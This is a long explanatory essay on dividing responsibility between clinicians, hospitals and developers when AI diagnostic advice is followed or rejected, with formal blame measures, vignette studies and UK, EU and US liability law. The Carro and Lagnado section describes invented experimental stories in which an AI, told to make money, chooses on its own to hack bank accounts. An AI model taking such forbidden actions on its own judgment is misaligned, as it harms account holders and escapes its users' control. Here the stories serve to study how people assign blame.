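The degrees also depend on the hospital's rules. A hospital might repeat a scan whenever either the software or the radiologist finds a bleed. If both miss a bleed, either could have prevented the mistake alone, so each has a degree of 1. If both report a bleed that isn't there, the patient has an unnecessary scan. Either error would have been enough to cause it, so each has a degree of only 1/2, even though neither was more careful than in the first case.

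A more serious difficulty is that the result depends on what someone chooses to include in the model. Suppose the radiologist dismissed the correct mark because she had learned to ignore the software after hundreds of false alarms. If the model includes only the mark and her decision, she alone is responsible. If it also includes the developer's choice of how readily the software raises an alarm, and a different choice would have kept her attentive, the developer's degree of responsibility is also 1. Chockler and Halpern acknowledge that the right choice of variables may not be obvious. In one of their examples, two children throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's rock arrives first. Her degree of responsibility is 1/2 in a simple model, but can be 1 in a model that includes whose rock hit the bottle.

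Douer and Meyer object that this measure applies only to a known set of actions and a known outcome, which makes it unsuitable for designing systems. Their objection is fair, but being limited to known events is an advantage for anyone investigating a particular death.

### Adding what the person believed

A degree of responsibility doesn't depend on what a person knew, so Chockler and Halpern also define a degree of blame, which is the degree of responsibility she could have expected to have, given what she believed before she acted. If only one of ten marksmen in a firing squad has live bullets, and none of them knows which one, that marksman has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the prisoner's death and the others have 0. But each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10.

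Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, also consider what it would have cost to act differently. In a simplified notation, their formula for comparing an act with one alternative is:

blameworthiness = *d* × (*N* − *c*) / *N*

Here *d* is how much the act raised the probability of the harm compared with the alternative, or 0 if it didn't raise it. The extra cost of the alternative, in time, effort or danger, is *c*, or 0 if there was none. *N* is a number greater than any of the costs, and the larger it is, the less the extra cost excuses the act. If there were several alternatives, the highest result counts.

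In the earlier example of 1,000 scans, 45 of the 140 flagged scans showed a bleed, as did 5 of the 860 cleared scans. Suppose a radiologist who knows these figures reports a scan as healthy without looking at it, and that a proper look would have revealed any bleed. For a flagged scan, *d* is 45/140, or 0.32. For a cleared scan, it is 5/860, or about 0.006. Carelessly rejecting the software's advice is about 55 times as blameworthy as carelessly following it, if looking would have taken the same effort. If *N* is 10 and the effort of looking is 1, her blameworthiness for the flagged scan is 0.29. If forty scans are waiting and the effort rises to 5, her blameworthiness falls to 0.16.

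This seems right about the flagged scan, but the tiny figure for the cleared scan is misleading if she never looks at cleared scans. Over 1,000 cleared scans, she would be more than 99% likely to miss at least one bleed. We should therefore assess her habit of skipping cleared scans as well as the single decision, or she could excuse each miss by pointing out how unlikely it was.

The result also depends on whose beliefs we use. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner give the example of a doctor who prescribes a drug that kills a patient with a heart condition. He honestly believed it was safe, but only because he was too lazy to read the warnings. They think we should use the probabilities he would have assigned if he had read them. This is sensible, but we then have to decide what he should have known before we can calculate anything, so the formula can't settle the philosophers' dispute about when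 ignorance excuses.

Using what we learn afterwards would be worse, because it introduces hindsight bias. Once the patient has died of a bleed, we know there was one, and *d* for the cleared scan rises from 0.006 to 1. Chockler and Halpern point out that some legal theories do consider what the person believed after acting, while others consider what she believed beforehand or should have believed.

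Although degrees of responsibility can add up to more than one, the degrees of blameworthiness in a group may add up to much less than one. In Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's example, fishermen exhaust the fish stocks, but each has a very low degree of blameworthiness because he reasonably expected the others to overfish whatever he did. Similarly, a developer might publish no error rates because it expects hospitals to ignore them, while hospitals don't train their staff because they don't expect to get any error rates. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest treating the group as a single agent, which could have prevented the harm, and then dividing the blame among its members, but they leave open how to divide it.

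### Assigning errors to people and AI

Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024), in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, assign responsibility for each error in a system where an AI decides alone when it is confident and refers the case to a person when it is not. They call an error inevitable if a person working alone would also have made it, and avoidable otherwise. They hold the person responsible for inevitable errors in the cases referred to her, and the AI and whoever designed the referral mechanism responsible for all other errors.

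Qi, Schölkopf and Jin tested the scheme on a set of chest X-rays, some of which showed pneumonia. A weak image-recognition model served as the AI, and a stronger one stood in for the doctor. The combined system made 158 errors, of which 73 were avoidable, 83 were inevitable but never referred, and two were inevitable and referred. Under the scheme, the simulated doctor was therefore responsible for two errors, and the AI and the designer for the other 156. The system's F1 score, which takes account of both missed cases and false alarms, was 0.831, compared with 0.896 for the simulated doctor alone. Qi, Schölkopf and Jin treat this drop as the blameworthiness of introducing the AI, and their framework allows a discount if the AI makes decisions cheaper.

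The scheme only partly fits advice, because the AI usually decides by itself. In referred cases, however, the person sees the AI's output before she decides. Suppose she would have been right alone but adopts the AI's wrong answer. This error is defined as avoidable, so the AI and the designer are responsible and she is not, even if she abandoned a correct reading without looking at the scan again. If she instead keeps her own wrong answer when the AI's was right, the error is defined as "inevitable" and she is responsible, even though she could have avoided it by following the AI.

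The simulated doctor would also have made the 83 inevitable errors that the AI never referred. Qi, Schölkopf and Jin admit that it may seem counterintuitive to hold the AI responsible for these errors, but they argue that an AI should always consider whether asking a person might help. That may be a good standard for designers, but it is a claim about what the AI ought to do and cannot be derived from a calculation of who caused the errors.

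## Whom do onlookers blame?

People who hear about a wrong decision usually blame someone without calculating each party's share of the blame. They may know only that a doctor used an AI system and that a patient died. Psychologists study these judgments with vignette experiments, in which people judge a short invented case whose details vary at random. In some experiments, people hold the human more responsible because an AI was involved, and in others they blame the AI more than the human. Many of these findings can differ without contradicting each other, because the researchers often asked different questions.

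### Sharing a mistake with an AI

In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) ran four online experiments with 1,801 people from English-speaking countries. Participants read about a person who processed loan applications with either a human colleague or an AI system. An internal investigation found that the team had made a mistake, but the story didn't reveal which partner had caused it. Participants then divided responsibility between the two on a slider from 0 to 100. Some imagined being the person on the team, while others judged someone else.

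| The team's mistake | Person judged | Person's share with a human partner | Person's share with an AI partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination (first experiment) | Participant | 41 | 48 |
| Falsified financial information | Someone else | 51 | 65 |
| Wrong file numbers | Someone else | 54 | 65 |
| Loans too large to repay | Participant | 48 | 59 |
| Discrimination (fourth experiment) | Someone else | 55 | 64 |
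| Discrimination (fourth experiment) | Participant | 45 | 56 |

The person's share of responsibility was 7 to 14 points higher when the partner was an AI. Even participants judging themselves took on more responsibility, although they had an obvious motive to blame the machine. In the first experiment, though, participants still assigned the AI slightly more than half.

Nyilasy and colleagues think that people see an AI as having little autonomy, because it works within limits set by others, and therefore expect its human partner to exercise judgment. In the second experiment, participants also rated how autonomous the two partners were, and these ratings accounted for about 5 of the 12 points by which the person's share of responsibility rose. Participants gave the ratings after assigning responsibility, however, so some may have adjusted them to fit. The other experiments found no support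 for two rival explanations, that an AI partner threatens people's self-worth and that people excuse it because they think it has less of a mind.

According to Nyilasy and colleagues, participants should have divided responsibility evenly, because nothing in the stories suggested that either partner was at fault. That would be reasonable if both partners were human. But someone who agrees with most philosophers that software can't deserve blame has to give the person all 100 points, since the slider didn't allow participants to assign any to the bank or the AI's developer. Participants also disagreed with one another much more when the partner was an AI. An average of 65 may therefore combine some people who gave the human nearly all the responsibility with others who gave most of it to the AI.

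The researchers did not preregister the experiments, meaning they did not publicly commit to an analysis plan before collecting the data. All the stories were invented and set in lending. Still, the effect appeared in every experiment and for both minor and serious mistakes, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

In these stories, nobody knows whether the AI advised the person or what she did with its advice, so the stories are not specifically about following wrong advice or rejecting right advice. An onlooker is more like a family told only that a radiologist and her software missed a bleed. The experiments suggest that the family will hold her more responsible than if she had shared the work with a colleague.

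### Following advice and defying it

*Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (Leib, Köbis and Soraperra, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment in which people could keep 100 points, worth real money, or keep 60 and give 40 to an environmental charity. Some first read advice from a person or from GPT-4, which recommended either the selfish or the generous option. The experiment made it clear what the advice was and whether the decision-maker had followed it.

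The researchers then asked 633 Americans to evaluate these choices. For each choice, an evaluator could spend up to 20 of their own points to punish the decision-maker, who lost three points for every point spent. Evaluators also divided responsibility between the decision-maker and the adviser. The table shows their average judgments of people who chose the selfish option.

| What the selfish person did | Adviser | Points spent on punishment | Decision-maker's share of responsibility |
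|---|---|---|---|
| Decided without advice | None | 5.4 | Not applicable |
| Followed selfish advice | Human | 4.4 | 62 |
| Followed selfish advice | AI | 4.3 | 64 |
| Defied generous advice | Human | 6.2 | 84 |
| Defied generous advice | AI | 6.0 | 83 |

Evaluators punished people who followed bad advice about a fifth less than people who had received no advice. Defying good advice increased the punishment by about 13%. Neither result differed significantly between human and AI advisers. Evaluators held people slightly more responsible for following an AI than for following a person, by about two points, but did not pay to punish them more. Leib and colleagues treat the responsibility ratings as exploratory.

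This helps reconcile two findings that seem opposed. Having an AI adviser reduces a person's blame for following bad advice compared with having no adviser, but leaves the person's blame unchanged or increases it compared with having a human adviser or partner. The increase was much larger in the lending stories, perhaps because nobody knew who had done what. Leib and colleagues' evaluators knew that the decision-maker had chosen freely, so they had less need to guess who was responsible from whether the partner was a human or an AI.

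The experiment is the most direct comparison of the two errors here, but a selfish choice is not the same as a mistaken diagnosis. The decision-makers knew exactly what each option would do, so the advice could encourage them but couldn't mislead them about the facts. A radiologist who follows wrong advice has a better excuse, because she can say it misinformed her, and one who rejects right advice may have honestly believed it was wrong. Evaluators also slightly increased the punishment of people who chose generously after selfish advice, so some of the extra punishment was for ignoring advice as such. But ignoring advice increased punishment much more when the choice was selfish.

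An older experiment on cars is closer to cases of honest mistakes. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) described cases in which a human and a machine shared control of a car that killed a pedestrian. When only one of them made a mistake, participants blamed that one more, whether it was the human or the machine. When both made mistakes, participants blamed the machine less than the human. A radiologist who rejects correct advice is like a human driver who alone makes a mistake, while one who follows wrong advice repeats the machine's mistake. If the analogy holds, onlookers will blame the radiologist more than the AI system in both cases.

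Other research on cars has found the reverse. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a study of mock jurors, contrasts Awad and colleagues' result with that of Franklin and colleagues, who found more blame for automated drivers in every situation they tested. It concludes that whether people blame the human or the machine more depends on how the two are compared. Someone who judges a machine driver more harshly than a human driver for the same accident can still blame the human more when the two share control of a car.

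A person can also make a mistake and then accept correct advice in time to prevent harm. In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) asked 157 people to play students planning their courses with a human adviser. In half of the versions, the adviser overlooked an invalid choice. The adviser then found the problem in a rule book, asked an AI assistant to check the schedule, or received an automatic warning from the assistant. The student always ended up with a valid schedule.

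Participants had less trust in an adviser who had made a mistake and were less willing to use that adviser again. They didn't trust the AI more for catching the mistake. The adviser lost somewhat less trust when an AI was involved, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the study was too small to rule out a modest effect. The AI was always right, so participants never had a reason to trust it less.

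Kim and colleagues infer that people still hold the human adviser responsible, but they measured trust, not responsibility. People can trust a forgetful adviser less without blaming him. The result is still discouraging for a doctor whose software corrects her in front of a patient. Even if she is right to accept the correction, the patient may trust her less because she needed it.

### Who chose the harmful act

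Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, varied how much freedom a person and an AI had in stories where one of them hacks bank accounts and someone loses money. British and American participants rated from 0 to 100 how much each party caused the loss and how much each was to blame. The two parties' ratings did not have to add up to 100.

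| What happened | Person as cause | AI as cause | Blame for the person | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The person tells the AI to hack accounts, and it does | 82 | 62 | 87 | 47 |
| The person tells the AI to make money, and it chooses to hack accounts | 51 | 80 | 50 | 74 |
| The AI chooses by itself to seek money and to hack accounts | 48 | 78 | 49 | 73 |
| The AI tells the person to hack accounts, and she does | 84 | 56 | 87 | 57 |
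| The AI tells the person to make money, and she chooses to hack accounts | 93 | 27 | 94 | 26 |

Participants blamed the AI more than the person when the AI had chosen the crime, and the person more in the other stories. This is compatible with the lending experiments, in which participants had to guess who had chosen what. If people assume that the human on a team usually makes the important choices, they will blame the human when they don't know what happened and the AI when they learn that it acted on its own initiative.

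Participants judged people and machines by somewhat different standards, however. They gave a person a blame rating of 87 both for ordering the crime and for carrying it out. They gave the AI 57 for ordering it and 47 for carrying it out. They did not blame the AI more when it chose its goal as well as its method. In that case they still gave the user about 49, although she had not asked the AI to make money.

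The stories in which the AI gives the instructions are the closest to a case of someone following wrong advice. They suggest that "the AI told me to" is a weak excuse when the person could have refused. But the person in these stories knew she was committing a crime, whereas a radiologist who accepts a wrong result usually thinks it is right. Carro and Lagnado would need a story about an honest mistake to find out how much this difference matters. Nobody in these stories rejects correct advice.

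Experiments that ask who caused a harm may also give different results from those that ask who deserves blame. When the computer science students interviewed in 1995 blamed a computer, they often seemed to mean only that it had caused the harm. In Carro and Lagnado's experiments, the two ratings were usually close. They differed most clearly when the AI hacked accounts on a person's orders. Participants then rated the AI a fairly important cause (62) but less blameworthy (47). This difference was still smaller than the effect of changing who chose the crime.

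Supervising a machine is different from acting independently alongside one. In *Who's to Blame?*, Meier, Wylie and Laham note that earlier research mostly considered either a single agent or a human supervisor, and they tested cases in which the human and the machine both acted autonomously. A radiologist who gets advice from software is closer to a supervisor, because the software's mark affects her report only if she accepts it.

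People may blame a supervisor for not intervening even if she played no part in the machine's decision. *The existence of manual mode increases human blame for AI mistakes* (Arnestad, Meyers and colleagues, 2024) compared autonomous systems that a person could take over with systems that no one could. In one of the experiments, described in Dinerstein's *The Illusion of Control* (2024), 136 Norwegians read about a self-driving car that swerved into traffic. They blamed the owner more if the car had a manual mode, even though the owner was not using it. The researchers found the same pattern in stories about a robot surgeon, an AI radiologist that mistook an early cancer for healthy tissue, and an AI that invested a widow's savings.

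Another experiment, with 454 Americans, investigated why. When a car had a manual mode, participants thought the person had done more to cause the accident and found it easier to imagine that she could have prevented it. Telling them that the AI was less likely than a human to make a mistake did not remove the effect. They seem to have thought the person might have done better that time, even if she would have done worse on average.

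The finding is relevant to following wrong advice, although the people in these stories had left the whole task to the machine. Software that only advises always has a manual mode, since the person can reject its output. If onlookers judge a radiologist the same way, they will notice that she was free to report the missed bleed and may pay little attention to whether she had time to find it. They may also reject the excuse that the software is usually more accurate than she is. Still, most of the 97 Americans in a separate survey wanted a manual mode in a self-driving car, even if it cost 10% more and the car drove better by itself.

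### Developers and hospitals

An onlooker who blames the radiologist may also think that someone else should pay. Participants who read Arnestad and colleagues' stories thought the manufacturer or the hospital was more liable than the human operator. When there was a manual mode, they considered the manufacturer or hospital less liable, but still more liable than the operator. A hospital that lets its staff overrule the software can therefore expect the public to blame it somewhat less, but not to excuse it.

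Choi, Kim and colleagues focus on the hospital in *Public reactions to hospitals after adverse events involving AI* (2026). According to the University of Cambridge, most earlier research examined the performance of medical AI or patients' general attitudes toward it. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Healthcare's AI problem isn't technology, it's trust* quotes the study's definition of adverse events as "unintended injuries caused by medical management rather than the patient's disease process". The article gives the example of diagnostic software that misinterprets an image and so delays treatment. Such delays don't fit the definition neatly, because a patient with a missed bleed is harmed by both the disease and the hospital's failure to treat it. Onlookers may therefore disagree about whether the harm was bad luck or the hospital's mistake, depending on how much they focus on the disease.

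Anger at an AI doesn't always extend to the organization that uses it, so it makes sense to study reactions to the hospital separately. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* cites an experiment with stories based on real AI failures. When a story described a moral violation, participants thought the AI had acted more wrongly, but they did not think worse of the organization, the programmers or the users.

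Developers are also some distance from the harm, but people readily blame them when they know what the developer did. Carro and Lagnado added a developer to two of the hacking stories. In one, the developer's tests had shown that the AI could attack banks, but the company released it anyway to beat its competitors. Participants thought the user who ordered the hacking was more blameworthy than the developer, but not significantly more of a cause, and they thought the developer was better able to foresee the harm. In the other story, the developer had skipped the tests and the AI had chosen to hack the accounts. Participants saw the developer and the AI as causes to a similar degree.

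Adding the developer lowered the user's ratings but hardly changed the AI's. The user's ratings fell more in the story about the skipped tests, even though this version also said that she had left the AI unsupervised, which should have counted against her. In another experiment, Carro and Lagnado described the AI as two components, a language model that planned the crime and a tool that carried it out. When the AI had chosen to hack the accounts, this description reduced the user's blame from 50 to 28, although her actions were the same.

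Some reductions of this kind may be due to the rating scale. Joo's 2024 paper *It's the AI's fault, not mine* found that people blame an AI more if they think it has a humanlike mind. Scimex's *We're more likely to blame AI for moral misdeeds* reports that these people also blamed the company less when they had to divide the blame among the parties, but not when they rated each party separately. Participants who must divide 100 points can give the AI more only by giving someone else less. Nyilasy and colleagues' slider has the same limitation, which may be one reason their participants gave the person so much of the blame they withheld from the AI.

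But the scale can't explain why the user's blame fell in Carro and Lagnado's experiments, because participants could blame the developer without blaming the user less. People seem to treat blame partly as if it had a fixed total. A family that learns the developer never tested its software properly may therefore become less angry with the radiologist, even if she signed the report without looking at the scan.

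## What do the law and professional rules say?

A patient whose doctor acted on a wrong report can claim compensation in two main ways. He can sue the radiologist or her hospital for negligence, or sue the software's developer for supplying a defective product. Negligence law already applies to doctors who use AI. Product liability law was poorly suited to software until recently, but the EU has extended it to cover software and Britain may do the same.

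### Negligence in four steps

A patient who sues for negligence must prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care and breached it by falling below the standard of care, and that the breach caused them harm of a kind the law compensates.

*Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* concludes that existing law can resolve most disputes about unintended harm. Lavy, Munden and colleagues drafted this legal statement for the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led body chaired by the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos. The taskforce published the final version in July 2026. The statement isn't binding, but the taskforce points out that English judges have adopted its earlier ones, according to Legal Futures.

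The duty of care is rarely in doubt. A radiologist owes one to every patient whose scan she reads, with or without software.

The standard of care is harder to apply. Under *Bolam*, a case from 1957, a doctor meets it if a responsible body of medical opinion supports what she did. Since *Bolitho* in 1997, a judge can reject that opinion if it doesn't stand up to logical analysis. Both tests still apply when a doctor uses AI, according to the law firm Clyde & Co's commentary, *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026). The court will need expert evidence about what a reasonable professional would have done with the same task in the same situation. It will count against the doctor if she did not understand the software well enough.

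To prove causation, the patient must show that he would probably have avoided the harm if the doctor had taken reasonable care. Suppose a patient died of a bleed, and prompt treatment would have raised his chance of surviving from 30% to 45%. He would probably have died anyway, so an English court would normally award nothing for his death, even if the doctor read the scan very carelessly. Some US states compensate patients for a lost chance.

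Many careless decisions never reach a court because the last step, harm, is missing. For example, if a colleague corrects a bad report in time, the patient has nothing to claim for.

The two errors raise different questions at the second and third steps.

| | She follows wrong advice | She rejects right advice |
|---|---|---|
| **Breach** | Would a careful radiologist have found the bleed on a scan that the software left unmarked? | Would a careful radiologist have acted on the mark? |
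| **Causation** | Would a proper reading have led to treatment in time to help? | Would acting on the mark have led to treatment in time to help? |
| **Her best defense** | The bleed was very faint and the software had a good record | The mark looked like one of the software's many false alarms |

When a clinician reasonably used an AI system and its output was wrong, Clyde & Co expects the defense to argue that she was not negligent in relying on it. If the court agrees, the claim against her fails. This defense is strong if she read the scan properly and the bleed was too faint to see, but weak if she never looked, because reading the scan was her job. However, *Bolam* bases the standard of care on professional practice, so if responsible radiologists came to accept a lighter check of scans that software had cleared, doing one might no longer be a breach.

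When a radiologist rejects correct advice, the software's mark is often on record, so it is easier to show that she was warned. She can still reply that other responsible radiologists dismiss such marks too. Whether that defence would satisfy *Bolitho* may depend on how likely a bleed was. In the earlier example, a flagged scan on which the radiologist saw nothing had a 7% chance of showing a bleed, and a repeat scan was worthwhile if the chance was above about 2%. Given those figures, a judge might well find it illogical to dismiss the flag. But if she tended to miss the same bleeds as the software, the chance was only 2.7%, and dismissing the flag would be much easier to defend. The court would therefore need to know how far her errors overlap with the software's.

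Medical Protection, an organization that defends doctors against claims, complains that clinicians may face allegations of negligence whether they follow an AI system's wrong advice or reject its correct advice. Phillips (2026), in *Doctors, Bots And The Buck*, sympathizes but defends the flexibility of negligence law, which lets a court examine everyone who supplied, bought or used the software. A patient could sue in either case, but to win would still have to prove that the doctor was careless.

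### Negligence by not using AI

A doctor might also be negligent for not consulting the software. Browne Jacobson's *Why professionals who ignore AI risk a negligence claim* describes the taskforce's example of a radiologist who fails to use a reasonably priced system that is extremely good at identifying tumors. The taskforce gives similar examples of an auditor who doesn't use AI to look for fraud among a huge number of transactions, and a solicitor who doesn't tell a client that AI could help review a large volume of documents.

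None of this creates a general duty to use AI. A court would ask whether a reasonable professional of similar rank and specialism would have used it, and the answer may change as AI improves. The radiologist example is a little artificial, since hospitals normally choose and pay for such systems. If her hospital never bought one, it would be more natural for the patient to complain against the hospital.

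A duty to use an AI system does not by itself require a professional to follow its advice. If careful radiologists use an AI detector because it finds bleeds they would miss, a radiologist may be negligent for switching it off or for copying its results without looking at the scans.

### What the hospital owes

A hospital can be vicariously liable if a radiologist it employs uses software carelessly. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) explains that this liability does not extend to the software itself, because software is not a legal person. For the same reason, a patient cannot sue the software.

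Under English law, hospitals also owe their patients a non-delegable duty, which means that a hospital remains responsible for care even when it gives the work to someone else. The taskforce's final statement applies this duty to AI, which the draft had not done. According to Mishcon de Reya, a hospital is likely to be liable if an AI causes harm that the hospital had a duty to prevent, even if the hospital was not negligent in allowing the AI's use. Clyde & Co thinks a National Health Service trust, the public body that runs a hospital, is unlikely to escape liability by arguing that the software was defective.

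This could help a patient whose radiologist reasonably followed wrong advice, but it is unclear how far it goes. English judges have usually treated the duty as making sure that somebody takes reasonable care, not as guaranteeing a correct diagnosis. If the developer, the hospital and the radiologist were all careful and the software still missed a faint bleed, the hospital could argue that it had met its duty. The taskforce's view helps patients more when somebody was careless but the patient can't show who.

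A patient may also struggle to prove causation if several parties were careless. Suppose a developer's poor testing, a radiologist's hurried reading and a hospital's slow response each added to the damage from a bleed, but none was necessary or sufficient to cause that damage. The taskforce sees no reason in principle why a court could not apply the rule of "material contribution", under which it may be enough that each party's breach contributed to the damage. This rule resembles the philosophical test of causation described earlier.

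A hospital that compensates a patient can try to recover some of the money from the developer, either under a contract or under the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978. Under the Act, the judge decides what share is just and equitable, considering how far each party was responsible for the damage. Judges therefore already divide responsibility without the kind of formula that engineers have proposed.

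The person who follows the advice is sometimes also the victim. The taskforce gives the example of someone who uses AI to plan a drive and takes the suggested route despite knowing that it is dangerous and that a safer one exists. If he is injured and sues, the court is likely to reduce his damages because he was partly at fault for his own injury, which the law calls contributory negligence. A patient who has to trust his radiologist's report is in a very different position because he usually has no safer alternative.

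### Why it is harder to sue the developer

A patient can sue a developer for negligence but may struggle to show what went wrong inside the company. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* reports the taskforce's view that a developer is more likely to be liable the more its system can do without human input. By that reasoning, a developer whose software only advises is less likely to be liable. The taskforce also thinks that developers of general-purpose AI models will not usually be liable for unforeseeable harms, according to Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?*. A patient may therefore have a weaker claim against the developer if the doctor asked a general chatbot for a diagnosis than if the doctor used software made for that purpose.

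Product liability is a form of strict liability, so the patient has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused his injury, but not that anyone was careless. Even so, a clinician's involvement creates several difficulties.

The patient must first show that the product was defective. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect, and nobody can expect a bleed detector to find every bleed. The detector in the earlier example missed five bleeds out of 50. If its developer had published that figure, one miss would be weak evidence of a defect. The patient would have a better claim if an update had made the detector much less accurate, or if it failed on one type of scanner and the developer had given no warning.

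He must also show that the defect caused the harm. The developer can reply that the radiologist was supposed to check the scan and would have found the bleed if she had. This argument doesn't always defeat the claim, since an injury can have two causes, but the developer couldn't make it if the software had acted alone.

In the United States, the developer may also have a defense under the learned intermediary doctrine, which lets manufacturers of prescription drugs and many medical devices meet their duty to warn by warning the doctor instead of the patient. Courts developed the doctrine because doctors can weigh a product's risks for a particular patient. If a developer clearly told radiologists that its detector misses small bleeds, it could argue that it had given the necessary warning, even if the patient had never heard of the software.

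A patient whose doctor rejected correct advice has almost no product liability claim, because the software worked. He might argue that the software was defective because its frequent false alarms led her to ignore its marks. He would then have to show that a safer setting was possible and that she would have paid attention to the marks under that setting. A setting with fewer false alarms might also have missed more bleeds.

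### Is software a product?

In England and Wales, the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which introduced strict product liability, was written with physical goods in mind and probably does not cover software supplied on its own. Clyde & Co suggests that scanning equipment with built-in AI might count as a product while a chatbot might not. A patient's rights after the same wrong result could therefore depend on whether the hospital bought the AI inside a machine or as a separate subscription.

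The Law Commission's *Product liability* proposes to end this distinction by extending the definition of a product to software and AI systems, however the supplier delivers them. The commission, which advises Parliament on law reform, opened a consultation on October 8, 2026, that runs until January 14, 2027. It expects to publish its final report in late 2027, and Parliament would then have to change the law for the proposal to take effect.

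The proposals would also help some claimants who face exceptional difficulty in proving a defect. According to The Legal 500's *First Sight Of Landmark Proposals To Reshape Product Liability* (2026), the claimant would first have to show an arguable case, and the risk could not be so widely known that society accepts it. The developer could then either try to prove that the product was not defective or accept the alleged defect and share the loss, with half of the damages as the starting point. The claimant would still have to prove that the defect caused the injury.

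Suppose the patient's full damages are £200,000. If the developer accepts the alleged defect, it would pay about £100,000. If it contests the defect, it would pay the full £200,000 if it loses and nothing if it wins. Leaving aside legal costs and other defenses, it should contest the defect only if it thinks it has a better than even chance of winning. A developer with good test records would therefore be more likely to contest the defect than one that never tested its software properly.

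The Legal 500's article objects that there is little evidence that current law favors defendants, because a claim can fail for good reasons. This is a fair objection to some of the proposals, but it is less persuasive about software, because if a patient can't bring a product claim at all, no court will consider its merits.

### The EU's new rules

The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product, even if the developer supplies it over the internet, and treats the provider of an AI system as its manufacturer, according to The Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026). The rules also cover software that doctors use in diagnosis or treatment, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

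The directive covers products that companies place on the market or put into service from December 9, 2026. The original text said "after" that date, but Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports a correction that moved the start forward by a day. Older products remain under the old rules, even if they injure a patient after the new rules take effect. Two patients with the same injury in 2027 could therefore have different rights if only one hospital's software went on sale before the start date.

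Several features of the directive should help a patient who sues a developer. A court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence once the patient shows that the claim is plausible. If the developer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect, a causal link or both if technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove. The developer can then try to disprove them. A developer that controls its software's updates cannot escape liability by showing that an update introduced the defect after the original sale.

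Article 13 matters most when the software's output reached the patient through a clinician. It says that a manufacturer's liability to the victim is not reduced even if someone else's act or omission also contributed to the damage. If a defective detector and a careless radiologist both missed a bleed, the patient could claim his full compensation from the developer, who could then try to recover part of it from the radiologist or her hospital. But the patient still has to prove a defect, and the rule does not help him if the software was right and the radiologist rejected its advice.

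EU countries have to write the directive into national law, and many were late. In late summer 2026, Reed Smith found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, while twelve countries had draft laws and five had made no known progress. *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (A&O Shearman, 2026) reports that Germany published its law on October 27. German courts will be able to order evidence from third parties as well as from the company the patient is suing. Ireland had still not published a draft on December 4, according to Matheson, although the government had said it would meet the deadline. Delay matters because a patient generally cannot enforce a directive directly against a private company.

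The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make negligence claims about AI easier, but withdrew it in 2025. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules in October 2026, while a leading center-right member argued that the EU already had enough regulation.

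The withdrawal of the 2022 proposal made less difference to the cases considered here than this dispute suggests. The proposal's preamble stated that there was no need to cover harm from a human decision when the AI had only provided information or advice. The Commission reasoned that tracing such harm to the person's act would not be unusually difficult. That is often true of a doctor's final decision, but the Commission overlooked how hard it may be for a patient to show why the doctor trusted the software, or whether she should have. If lawmakers revive the proposal, they will have to change this exclusion for it to help a patient whose doctor followed wrong advice.

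### Doctors' duties in the United States

Medical malpractice (negligence by a health professional) is mainly a matter of state law in the United States. The four steps are similar to those in England, but a jury often decides whether the doctor met the standard of care. AJMC's *FAQs About AI in Radiology* (2026) explains that physicians answer for malpractice whether or not they used AI, and that no federal statute divides this responsibility between the physician and the software. Hospitals may also be liable, depending on the facts. Brian Sheppard, a law professor quoted in the article, says that software companies usually have little exposure and may use their growing bargaining power to protect themselves further. Mock trials suggest that jurors may treat a doctor who wrongly followed AI advice differently from one who wrongly rejected it.

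Some of this could change as AI systems begin to act with less supervision. In *The liability battle over medical AI is coming* (Tanner, 2026), Brian Anderson, head of the Coalition for Health AI, says that health care providers are liable in most states but that Utah was considering shared liability. He also mentions Doctronic, which is testing AI-assisted prescription renewals in Utah and has bought malpractice insurance. These developments concern systems that do more than advise, so they may not help a radiologist who signs every report herself.

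Doctors also answer to the state medical boards that license them. The Federation of State Medical Boards adopted *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice* (2024) as guidance for the boards. The federation states that "failure to apply human judgment to any output of AI" violates a physician's professional duties (quoted in Law360). The guidance is not binding, but, as JD Supra notes, the federation's members have the power to regulate physicians.

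Unlike negligence, a breach of this professional duty doesn't depend on whether the patient is harmed. A doctor who copies AI advice without thinking breaches the duty even if the advice is right and the patient recovers. The patient has nothing to sue her for, but a board could still object to how she worked. However, a board is much more likely to hear about a careless doctor if her patient was harmed.

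A 2024 federal rule on "patient care decision support tools" adds duties for hospitals. It was issued under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which prohibits discrimination in health care. From May 2025, it required organizations that receive federal health funding to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use factors such as race, sex, age or disability, and to reduce any resulting risk of discrimination. One such tool is an older formula for kidney function that gave different results for Black patients. A hospital can't excuse its use of a biased tool simply by saying that someone else built it. But the rule does not specify when doctors should reject a particular recommendation, and it does not make them liable for every wrong one.

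The FDA's rules affect how much checking happens before software reaches a doctor. Congress exempted some decision support software, though not bleed detectors, if it meets several conditions. One is that clinicians must be able to independently review the basis for the software's recommendation, so that they don't have to rely primarily on it. A program that recommends a drug and shows the guideline and patient data behind the recommendation might qualify if it also meets the other conditions.

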